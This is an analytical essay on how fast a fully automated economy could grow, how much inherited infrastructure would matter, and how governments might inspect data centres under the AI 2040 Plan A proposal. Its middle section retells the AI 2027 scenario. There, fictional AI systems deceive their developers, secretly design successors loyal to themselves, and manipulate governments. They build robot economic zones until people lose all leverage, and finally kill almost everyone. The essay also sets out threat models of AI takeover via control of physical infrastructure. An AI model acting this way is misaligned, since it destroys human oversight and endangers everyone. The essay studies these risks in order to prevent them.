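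Suppose the economy with 200 machines starts with 160 in power plants and only 40 in workshops. Ignoring wear, the workshops build 40 machines in the first year. If all of these go into workshops, the workshops build another 80 in the second year. If those also go into workshops, power plants and workshops have 160 machines each, and the economy can grow at its maximum rate.

| Year | Machines, if the mix starts out wrong | Machines, if it starts out right |
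|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 240 | 300 |
| 2 | 320 | 450 |
| 3 | 480 | 675 |
| 4 | 720 | about 1,013 |

From the second year on, both economies have the same mix and grow by 50 percent a year. The wrong start no longer slows the first economy's growth, but it leaves that economy permanently 29 percent smaller than the second, or about ten months behind.

A ten-month delay would matter little to an economy with no rivals, but it might matter a great deal to competitors. Binder points out that when production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times as much production. If two countries grow equally fast, the one that inherits more power plants and machine tools could keep its lead indefinitely. Inherited infrastructure might then have more effect on who is ahead than on how fast the world economy eventually grows.

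The model also leaves out the increasing returns that caused lock-in in Arthur's model. It has constant returns, so doubling every input doubles output. It therefore can't show that a fast-growing economy would escape lock-in to a particular technology.

### How old the capital would be

Another way to judge how much the past would matter is to ask how much of the economy's capital would be old. Suppose investment has been growing at a rate g for a long time and capital wears out at a rate d. Investment made a years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−ga), and a fraction e^(−da) of it is left. Adding up everything older than T years and dividing by the total gives

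share of capital older than T years = e^(−(g+d)T).

The table uses T = 4 and d = 0.05, which means that about 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

| Growth of output | Share of capital more than four years old |
|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 73% |
| Doubles every 20 months | 16% |
| Doubles every year | 5% |

At present growth rates, nearly three-quarters of the equipment in place when a new AI system arrives would be more than four years old. If output doubled every year, that share would be about a twentieth, so durable equipment alone could hardly lock the economy into earlier choices.

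But the formula assumes that fast growth has already lasted a long time. During the first few years, old capital would still matter a lot. Suppose power supply takes four years to double. About 82 percent of the original plants would still be working at that point, and they would provide 41 percent of the larger supply. Their share would fall to around 9 percent only when the supply was eight times as large, which takes nearly eight years in the middle row of the earlier table.

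New infrastructure might also be less durable. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, Forethought's podcast interview with Binder, covers why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. Much of the reason is probably the time value of money. If an owner can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, about 78 percent of the value of a very long-lasting building comes from its use after the fifth year. If the owner can earn 56 percent a year, that share falls to 6 percent, and paying much extra for a building that lasts decades would make little sense.

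### Could machines do all the work?

Everything so far depends on full automation. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, a comment on the podcast, objects that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This seems fair, because input-output tables can show how fast machines could multiply if they did all the work, but not whether they will ever be able to do it all.

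Binder answers that a few tasks left to people wouldn't slow growth much at first. If one task in 20 still needed humans, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. This works only if the freed workers can learn the remaining task and are willing to do it where the factories are.

Not every job has to be automated. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes *bottleneck work*, which is essential for growth to continue unhindered, from *accessory work*, which is not. In Restrepo's theory, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some accessory work to people. For example, people could keep working as singers and babysitters without slowing steel production.

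A bigger problem for the model would be a long delay between automating mental work and automating physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) explores this possibility. The paradox is that some things people find easy, such as handling objects, are very hard for machines. In one illustrative example, it takes about 11.5 years to automate all the mental work and about 92 years to automate the physical work.

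That 80-year gap follows from assuming that an hour of physical work takes about ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and that the world's computing capacity grows by only about 22 percent a year. If capacity doubled every year, the gap would shrink to 23 years. The 22 percent rate is probably too pessimistic, since Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power of AI chips per dollar doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 41 percent a year even if spending stays flat.

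Even a gap of 23 years would change what a later AI system inherits. Very capable AI would spend those years planning things that people still had to build. Growth would be slower than in Binder's model, and much more of the capital would be old.

### Could chip factories keep up?

A reader of the LessWrong series made the narrower objection that chip production might limit growth even if machines could do everything. Advanced chip production is very complex and slow to expand, and more money might not speed it up enough. The reader thought chips might become the limit only after several doublings.

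djbinder replied that chips would be a small part of the economy's capital even at pessimistic prices, and that expanding the industry could make up for long lead times. He added that he hadn't investigated this in detail, and that the problem might be hidden because the tables group chips with other products.

Even a cheap part can hold up production if nobody can get enough of it, so the small share is not a complete answer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the initial supply of chips could control four times the initial number of robots. If robots double every year and chips every two years, then after four years there are 16 times as many robots and just enough chips for them. From then on, the number of robots can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

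The amount of spare capacity depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. The model's central estimate is that a server with eight chips can replace about 130 people. At that rate, the 400,000 chips that Oracle planned for Abilene could do the work of 6.5 million people, enough for a very large first wave of robots. But estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing as the central estimate, Abilene could replace only 65,000 people.

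Chips therefore seem unlikely to prevent the first doubling if the central estimate is about right, but they could slow later ones. Factories for older chips might be easier to expand because they don't need the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. If advanced chips did become the limit, the few factories that can make them would be one of the most important things a later AI system inherited, and the factories' owners could decide who could expand.

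### Land, permits, owners and standards

Earlier machines would use up some of the best resources before later ones arrived. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would require mining about as much copper as has ever been mined. Copper ore now averages about 0.5 percent copper. By the time the economy was five times as large, miners would be working ore with about half that concentration, which takes roughly twice the equipment per ton of copper.

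This would hardly slow overall growth, since mining is only about 1 percent of output and aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is a harder limit, because Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. At today's costs, an economy that used solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead of fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

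The model doesn't track where anything is, so it can't show when good sites would run out. The United States uses roughly 500,000 megawatts on average. Supplying this from solar would take about 16,500 square miles at the panel density that Newkirk and colleagues assumed. Between the seventh and eighth doublings, the panels would cover the contiguous states. Land therefore wouldn't limit the first few doublings of the whole economy, but a place like Loudoun County can run out of land much sooner.

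Permits could matter from the start. The model's construction delays are short because companies can build quickly when nothing stops them. Tesla, for example, built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. But a grid connection in the United States can take four to seven years. The effect of such waits on growth is easy to estimate if all new capital has to wait for τ years. Capital that starts work today then comes from investment made τ years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ). If the growth rate without any wait is g₀, the new rate g satisfies

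g × e^(gτ) = g₀.

The 71-industry model gives g₀ = 0.71 for factories running around the clock. With this value, output doubles in about a year without a wait, 1.3 years with a half-year wait, and 2.7 years with a four-year wait. Slow permits would therefore greatly reduce growth, though it would still be very fast by today's standards.

They would also make sites that already had permission more valuable. Yicai's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元，预计2027年初交付* (2026) reports that Foxconn will build data center modules in Houston that can be running as little as 14 days after delivery if the customer's site is ready. With modules like these, nearly all the waiting would be for land, permits and power. As machines build faster, a developer would therefore gain more by inheriting a site that already has all three.

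Binder doubts that regulation could stop an industrial explosion for long. If one state or country refused, construction would move to another, and the profits would tempt every government. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly suggests that growth across the whole industrial supply chain might involve China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and more permissive rules. Data center developers facing local limits in Virginia have already looked elsewhere. But a permissive country would still need chips and machine tools, and it would depend on other countries for any it couldn't make.

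The model also assumes a single planner, rather than separate owners, who sends each machine wherever it will add most to growth. In a real economy, a power company may have promised its output to other customers, and whoever controls automated factories may want them to build something other than more factories. Separate owners may also struggle to agree on a change that would benefit them all, as the Southern railroads did until their cartel organised one.

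Standards could outlast everything else. When a factory builds a copy of itself, it also copies the voltages, pipe fittings and data formats that its machines use. After years of annual doubling, only 5 percent of the equipment would be more than four years old, but all of it might still follow the original standards. The age of the equipment can therefore greatly understate how long a design will last.

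Fast growth could also make a standard easy to abandon if new equipment didn't have to work with the old. Builders could switch to a better design immediately, and within four years the old one would be down to 5 percent of the total without anyone scrapping a machine early. But if new equipment had to connect to what was already there, as on a railway, each builder would have a reason to keep the old standard. With output doubling every year, waiting four years to switch would leave about 16 times as much equipment to convert.

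## Robot zones in the AI 2027 scenario and the loss of human leverage

In Binder's model of an automated economy, a planner decides what every machine does. The factories multiply at the same rate whether the planner is a government, a company or an AI system, but the difference would matter a great deal to the people living near them. New factories give more options to whoever directs them, and can leave everyone else with fewer if robots take over work that people could once have refused to do.

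*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how this might happen, but it is an imagined scenario, not evidence. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-writers based it on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, though they call predicting such events an impossible task. In the story, people first build the factories on instructions from AI, and AI later builds them with robots. The scenario is useful because its dates, quantities and decisions make it easier to see what its conclusion depends on.

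### How the zones grow

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops a series of AI systems that each help to design the next. One of them, Agent-4, has goals its developers did not intend. In October 2027 a committee of company and government representatives considers the warning signs. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The vote leads to the darker of the scenario's two endings, in which Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company.

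At the end of 2027, Agent-5 has a lot of computing power and influence but almost no machinery. People could probably still shut it down if it openly tried to seize power, so it makes itself useful to officials instead.

In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while a Chinese AI system makes the same case in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive the usual rules to build factories and laboratories quickly. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

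The zones make some consumer goods and some weapons, but most of their capacity goes into building more factories. By the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month. UBTECH's new factory can make 10,000 humanoid robots a year, so matching the zones would take 1,200 factories like it. In the scenario, the zones reach that rate by converting existing factories. The United States builds about a million cars a month, and converting a tenth of its car factories might initially yield 100,000 robots a month. Agent-5 therefore starts with an industrial base that people built for other purposes.

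In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both populations, but the old systems have secretly designed it to serve their own goals. Consensus-1 inherits the existing factories and robots. The zones are overcrowded by late 2029, so new ones open around the world, with little opposition because the early investors have become trillionaires. By early 2030 the robot economy has also filled large parts of the ocean, and it gets permission to expand into areas where people live. A few months later, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

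| Time in the scenario | What the AI system still needs from people | What people could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Computing, permission and nearly all physical work | To keep its data centers running |
| 2028 | Land, permits, money, materials and construction workers | Any of these |
| Late 2029 | Land for new zones | The land, though armed drones could take it |
| Mid-2030 | Nothing | Nothing that would stop it |

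The expansion into the ocean by 2030 doesn't fit the scenario's earlier figures for robot production. If production doubled every year after reaching a million a month, the zones would have made fewer than 30 million robots by early 2030. That is about a third of the number of motor vehicles the world builds in a year, and too few to fill the ocean. The zones would have to grow much faster, which the scenario allows for by comparing future robots to insects and bacteria. But people could lose their leverage even without that growth, because the zones only have to become self-sufficient.

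### When people can no longer refuse

According to *AI 2027*, the last month people had any plausible chance of controlling their future was probably December 2027, before either government sets up a zone. The factories therefore don't cause the loss of control in this story. Agent-5 already has so much influence over the people who could refuse that they are unlikely to.

The factories eventually make human refusal ineffective. In early 2028, a government that became suspicious could withhold permits, and workers could stay at home, with no robot workforce to replace them. By 2030, the same decisions would achieve nothing. MacAskill's point that a course can persist because nobody chooses to leave it applies here, but in the scenario people also gradually lose the ability to leave.

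In the scenario's other ending, the committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a system whose reasoning people can follow. Both countries still build special economic zones full of robots run by AI managers, but people survive and most live well. The outcomes are opposite because the system directing the factories has different goals. Even in this ending, most people have little leverage, because a small committee controls the AI and nearly all government revenue comes from AI companies.

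### The argument without the story

The scenario's details could all be wrong and the argument behind it could still hold. It has three premises:

1. People have leverage as long as production needs their labor and consent.
2. Automated supply chains remove that need.
3. A later AI system that directs those supply chains inherits the means to act without people.

If all three are true, people could no longer stop such a system by refusing to cooperate.

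In their research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar write that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. They therefore expect faster industrial growth to make a takeover possible sooner, other things being equal. An AI system that exists only in data centers depends on people to run the power plants, replace broken chips and make new ones. If it killed those people, it would soon stop working. Robots that could do all these jobs would remove that restraint.

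This argument is about what an AI system could do. The catastrophe in *AI 2027* also requires a system that has a goal people would resist, and the scenario assumes that Agent-4's training produces one. A different argument reaches a similar conclusion without that assumption.

### Losing influence without a hostile system

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system plotted against them. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also have to serve people reasonably well because they depend on people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate acts, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

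In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of output. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. If AI did the work, less money would reach households by default, and companies would have less reason to make what households want. They might instead invest in computing infrastructure for other AI-run companies.

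Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and nobody finds it profitable to maintain the supply chains people depend on. Virginia's rising electricity bills reflect a mild form of this competition for energy.

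Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that badly harm their followers have tended to disappear when the followers' communities failed. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could keep such ideas going without human followers. They could also produce propaganda, or artificial companions that people prefer to other people, faster than societies learn to cope with them.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a government raises 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. If a tenth of the population stops working in protest, the government loses 8 percent of its revenue. Now suppose automation raises revenue to 300, but only 15 comes from ordinary people. The same protest costs the government half a percent of its revenue. If AI also runs the police, the government no longer has to worry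 that officers will refuse to break up the protest.

These losses can reinforce one another. When wages collapse, voters might ask the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would replace the lost wages, but people would then rely on a government that had little need for them. Meanwhile, the companies could spend part of their growing profits on lobbying and on persuading the public that the tax was too high. Kulveit and colleagues say this shifts the burden of protecting people's economic position to a political system that is weakening too.

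Loudoun County is a small real-world test of the claim about revenue. It relies heavily on data center taxes, yet its board restricted new data centers, so residents still had influence. The board also backed the industry's tax exemption, so the money may have influenced it too. But Loudoun needs its residents in ways that a fully automated country would not.

### What people have besides their labor

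Pensioners and children do little paid work, but democracies protect them and spend a lot on them. This suggests that law, voting and ordinary concern for others can protect people whose labor nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these protections partly grew out of states' dependence on their citizens. They cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they needed citizens' taxes and military service.

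Their main evidence comes from *rentier states*, whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Such governments can more easily ignore the public and buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. Norway is a counterexample, since it has earned enormous sums from oil and remained a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so the order may matter. Countries that set firm rules for sharing AI wealth and limiting its owners' power before the wealth arrives may be able to keep those rules afterward. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its courts and police, so its example doesn't show what would happen if that need disappeared too.

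### How long production will need people

A few remaining human jobs could provide a lot of leverage. Suppose a supply chain has 20 steps and people do only one of them. They might earn a small fraction of the income, but a strike at that step would stop the whole chain. Leverage could therefore remain high long after wages had become a small part of the economy, and then vanish when robots learned the last job. It could vanish earlier if factories kept large stocks of parts. For example, a strike would fail if robots could learn the job in three months and the factories had enough parts to last six months.

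Workers in *AI 2027* have this kind of leverage in 2028, when the zones still need construction workers and supplies from the ordinary economy. They are paid very well because the zones need them, but they are building their own replacements. In an illustrative model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages also rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. High wages could make it hard to persuade people to refuse the work while they still have this leverage.

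In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to expect the transition to take longer. They think AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but that people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients won't get the drugs until clinical trials are over. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

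A serious objection to the AI 2027 scenario's timetable is that a new factory needs suppliers, trained staff and customers as well as a good design, and much of that work is open-ended. The robot zones partly answer this objection, because governments create them to remove the legal causes of delay. But waiving permits doesn't shorten other delays, such as the wait for a large gas turbine.

Slow organizations give people more time to act but don't determine how they use it. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve every obstacle, and they ask how drug testing could become faster. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, also treats electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and both eventually spread almost everywhere. If automation spread as widely over several decades, the argument about leverage would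 still apply, although institutions would have far longer to prepare.

People could also decide never to automate everything, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge. A country might require human operators at power stations even after robots could do the job better. People would then keep some leverage, but the rule would cost money, and rivals without one might grow faster.

### Owners, courts and off switches

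An AI system can direct a factory without owning it. Factories have addresses, owners and creditors, and they can't copy themselves to another country overnight as software can. An owner can dismiss the AI manager, a court can order the factory to close, and a government that waived its rules can restore them.

In *AI 2027*, people keep most of their formal powers over the robot zones almost to the end. Investors own shares in the zones, and governments approve their expansion. They don't use these powers to stop the expansion, because the investors are getting rich, each government fears the other, and the AI system they would be acting against also advises them. Law and ownership protect people only if those in charge learn about a problem in time, want to stop it, and have someone to carry out their orders.

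The contrast between Virginia's Digital Gateway and xAI's turbines in Southaven suggests that these powers also weaken once a site is running. In both places people were in charge and an ordinary court heard the case. If the owners or officials relied on AI for their information, stopping a working site would probably be harder.

The design of a site affects how easily people could stop it. If a zone buys electricity from a grid with human operators, those operators have a way to shut it down. A zone with its own power plants and robot repair crews would lack this outside check on a later AI system if robots also eventually ran the plants.

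### Would people stand by?

In a 2026 paper, Jedlička argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and other accounts underestimate resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. People whose jobs AI threatens today are often highly skilled and may be better at organizing. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI.

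Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, may handle job losses differently from the United States or China. This counts against the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the loss of human influence would be global. He considers *AI 2027* more realistic in this respect because it includes conflict between states. But both governments in the scenario build zones because of that conflict, so disagreement between countries can speed up automation as well as slow it down.

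Jedlička's most original idea is the *social singularity*, the point at which people's expectation of extremely advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. This reaction could come before the technology does, so a frightening forecast like *AI 2027* might help prevent the events it describes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* considers whether people would notice and organize, but argues that companies and countries that held back would lose to those that didn't. The main disagreement is over how strong the resistance would be, and history gives limited guidance. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. The writers' strike worked because the studios still needed writers. Resistance therefore has its best chance while production depends on the people resisting. Jedlička also accepts that disempowerment or an AI takeover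 remains possible, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those already in power.

### What has changed since the scenario appeared

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to reach roughly human-level general ability, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for an AI system that can outdo the best human programmers by a year and a half.

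*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened by February. Progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

Their forecasts had already begun to move earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding at a leading AI company had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the dates had moved slightly earlier still.

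The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect 2027 to bring an AI system that a company would prefer to the best human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. The scenario has such a system in August 2027. They changed their minds after METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. If METR is right, the speedup of research from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. METR's range is wide, though, from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed.

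These revised dates are for coding and AI research, which need little new machinery. They are much weaker evidence of when a factory could run without people. If robots took another decade to learn the physical work, people would have longer to decide what a very capable system should be allowed to build and who can inspect it. Kokotajlo's group has since proposed a plan for using such time, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

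## Inspectable data centers in the AI 2040 proposal

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for avoiding both futures it had described in *AI 2027*. The plan is also written as a detailed story, but the group calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

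In the AI 2040 story, companies keep building data centers, but a rival government can inspect each new one and disable it if the agreement fails. The plan is meant to determine in advance what later AI systems will inherit, so that people can still slow them down. At first, people build most of this infrastructure for AI. The agreement is imagined, but the inspection methods come from engineering studies and a few prototypes.

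### Where the chips would go

The agreement starts with new chips because only a few companies can make them. As Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the important designers and factories are all in the United States, China or places that one of them strongly influences. Both governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check the factories.

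The governments would also have to find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centers large enough to need a whole power plant's output, and sales records would help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments would locate 98.5 percent of the chips this way. The owners would then move their chips to licensed sites that the other country could inspect.

Kokotajlo describes the next steps in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In 2029 AI development stops for about six months. Engineers use the time to refit existing data centers so the buildings can serve customers but can't train large models. Training then moves to new data centers designed for inspection.

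In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau describes auctions of permits for new compute and robots. The limits would let the economy at most double each year, still far faster than any large economy has grown. Automated industry would stay in special economic zones, as in *AI 2027*, but all the countries involved would closely monitor the zones.

Each side could also disable the other's new data centers. One method is to design chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. Since someone might find a way around the code, the plan also puts the buildings within the rival's reach. American companies would build in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese companies would build in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, China could seize the American sites, though their operators would probably destroy the chips first. Seizing a site in Mongolia would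 be much less likely to start a major war than attacking a data center in Northern Virginia.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains why the sites have to be exposed. If they were farther from the rival, their owner might try to defend them, or neither side might bother to destroy them. Both countries would also keep a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what each had before the deal, and could return to roughly that balance if the deal collapsed.

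### What an inspector would measure

Inspectors would focus on compute because advanced AI requires it, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. Chips are also easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025).

An inspector has to confirm that the work an operator declares is genuine and that nobody is doing undeclared work at known or hidden data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), explains how to do both.

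Suppose an operator says that some of its chips ran a particular model on Tuesday to answer customers' questions. A device on the cables between the chips records a *hash* of the passing data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Later, the inspector picks a few moments at random, and the operator supplies the data for those moments. The hashes show whether anyone has altered it. A separate group of chips that both sides trust then runs the declared model on the same inputs and compares the results.

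Repeating all the work would take a second data center, but a sample can be enough. Suppose 1 percent of the recorded work is secretly training a new model, and the inspector repeats 500 randomly chosen pieces. The chance that none of them belongs to the secret training is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. The inspector has to allow for small differences between the repeated and recorded results, because a model can produce slightly different numbers each time it runs on the same input.

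Inspectors can check declared training in a similar way. The operator saves copies of the model during training, and the inspector repeats the training steps between two copies to see whether the first leads to the second.

Sampling can't reveal unrecorded work, so inspectors would also measure how much electricity the chips use. If the power readings suggest 100 units of computation and the declared work accounts for only 85, the operator would have to explain the other 15. These estimates are imprecise, so a small amount of undeclared work could fall within the margin of error. The problem gets worse as data centers grow, because an unexplained 1 percent is 1,000 chips at a site with 100,000 and 10,000 chips at a site with a million.

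Inspectors can check a data center's work without taking away the model, the code or anyone's messages. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which confidential data never leaves the data center, even in encrypted form. Isolated computers examine the evidence, and the other government learns only what both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the declared work matches the record. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data center for such examinations. Either arrangement would reduce the conflict between inspection and the security perimeters that protect model weights.

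### Which parts already exist

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Each could work alone, but they would be more reliable together.

| Method | What it can reveal | What is still missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which programs the chips run | Well-tested open designs, and chip companies willing to adopt them |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | Suitable taps, and software that matches the traffic to declared work |
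| Power meters and other sensors | How much calculation a site does | Better estimates of normal power use, and tests for faked work |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees know | How many people know about a violation, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | How well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | How often it would succeed, and whether other countries would believe it |

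Governments could start using the last three methods with little preparation. The technical methods need more work, and Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around them until there is substantial progress. In 2025 states couldn't verify rules about what data centers compute, but Harack and colleagues think they could do so after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner.

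The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reports that the technology could be ready in one to two years, and Kokotajlo thinks a crash program would take 6 to 18 months. These estimates may be right for equipment that works when operators cooperate. Finding out whether the equipment works against a state that is trying to defeat it could take longer.

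Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that uses network taps to check work on one rack of Nvidia chips, while a large campus has thousands. The design in the system overview is also intended for chips already in use and avoids relying on any chip that both countries would have to trust, so if it works, governments won't need to wait for chip companies to redesign their products.

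A much simpler method, which needs no new technology, is for inspectors to visit every large data center and touch the chips to confirm that they are cold and switched off. Kokotajlo says governments could do this today, but the chips would earn nothing until engineers had built a better method.

### Paying now or refitting later

Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that inspection features would then add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center. Whether an owner should pay for these features before any agreement exists depends on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

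As an illustration, suppose a company is building a $50 billion campus. Fitting the checks during construction would cost 0.5 percent, or $250 million, while adding them to the finished campus would cost $2 billion. If p is the chance that the company will need them, paying now makes sense when

p × $2 billion > $250 million,

so p has to be above 12.5 percent. At a 20 percent chance, the company would spend $250 million to avoid an expected cost of $400 million.

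A refit could also leave the chips idle. If the campus has 400,000 chips, as Oracle planned for Abilene, and each would rent for $2.40 an hour, a year of idleness would cost about $8.4 billion in lost rent. Even a short interruption could cost more than the equipment.

| What the company counts | Cost of checks now | Cost of checks later | Chance at which paying now breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
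| Equipment only | $0.25 billion | $2 billion | 12.5% |
| Equipment and 6 idle months during the refit | $0.25 billion | $6.2 billion | 4% |
| Equipment and 18 idle months during the refit | $0.25 billion | $14.6 billion | 1.7% |
| Equipment, 6 idle months during the refit, and opening one month late now | $0.95 billion | $6.2 billion | 15% |

Kokotajlo's group estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments adopt something like its plan. Assuming six idle months, even a 5 percent chance justifies the checks, unless fitting them delays the campus's opening by a month. A developer paying extra for gas turbines to save time will care much more about that delay than about the $250 million.

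Much of the idle time would come from waiting for someone to develop the equipment. A government could shorten every later refit by paying for this development early, including at campuses whose owners had bought none of the equipment. Paying early looks like a better first step than requiring every new data center to install devices that may not meet the final rules. But a requirement could make sense once the designs are stable. Kokotajlo thinks all new data centers would then have the checks within a few years, without interruption.

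The calculation also treats the chance of an agreement as fixed, but governments would be more willing to sign if they didn't have to shut down much of the AI industry first. Each campus with checks already in place would make an agreement slightly more likely, but its owner has little reason to pay for that benefit.

### Chips that inspectors never find

A government could sign the agreement and secretly keep some chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that if China began preparing a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 0.5 percent, equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

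That would be a very large project to hide. At the power consumption that Newkirk and colleagues assumed in their comparison of energy sources, 1.5 million chips would need about 1,400 megawatts, more than the planned Abilene campus. Newer chips would need less power for the same amount of computation. In one version of the story, China hides the project beneath a hydroelectric power station, where it wouldn't need visible power lines to carry electricity across the country.

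*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the hidden project's compute at about a thirtieth of what leading AI companies had before the deal. Alexander reports that the project would take more than a decade to reach an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems that do AI research improve one another faster and faster. This is partly why the plan sets 2040 as the date for superintelligence. Still, *Five counterintuitive insights*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a hidden project about a 20 percent chance of overtaking the inspected ones or being on course to do so.

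Kokotajlo's general answer to people who think this much compute would be enough to reach superintelligence is that if a hidden project could do it in two years, today's companies, with far more chips, could do it in a few months. The world would then be in even greater danger without a deal. This is a good argument for trying to slow the large companies, but it doesn't show that inspections would be enough to prevent a disaster.

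Chip smuggling today could make a later agreement harder to verify. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. If the Chinese government doesn't know where all the smuggled chips are, it can't show them to American inspectors even if it wants to. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the restrictions properly or repealing them.

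### Algorithms that need fewer chips

Inspecting data centers would achieve little if someone found an algorithm that could train dangerous AI on a few chips. One critic in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thinks researchers will probably find such an algorithm and publish it. He would restrict what they can publish or teach, as the United States has done with military radar since the Second World War.

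The AI 2040 proposal requires companies to publish their architectures, training methods and records of what their research clusters are doing, although model weights and conversations with customers stay private. Kokotajlo doubts that occasional inspections are enough, because a company could break the rules between visits or disguise a dangerous experiment as harmless. Public records would give rival companies and outside scientists a chance to notice either.

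Anyone running a hidden project could also read them. The co-author compares three policies and gives rough personal estimates of how large the downsides of openness might be.

| Policy | AI progress that hidden projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all research methods | 38% | 90% |
| Let selected auditors publish edited reports | 24% | 40% |
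| Keep methods secret and publish only whether companies comply | 7% | 0% |

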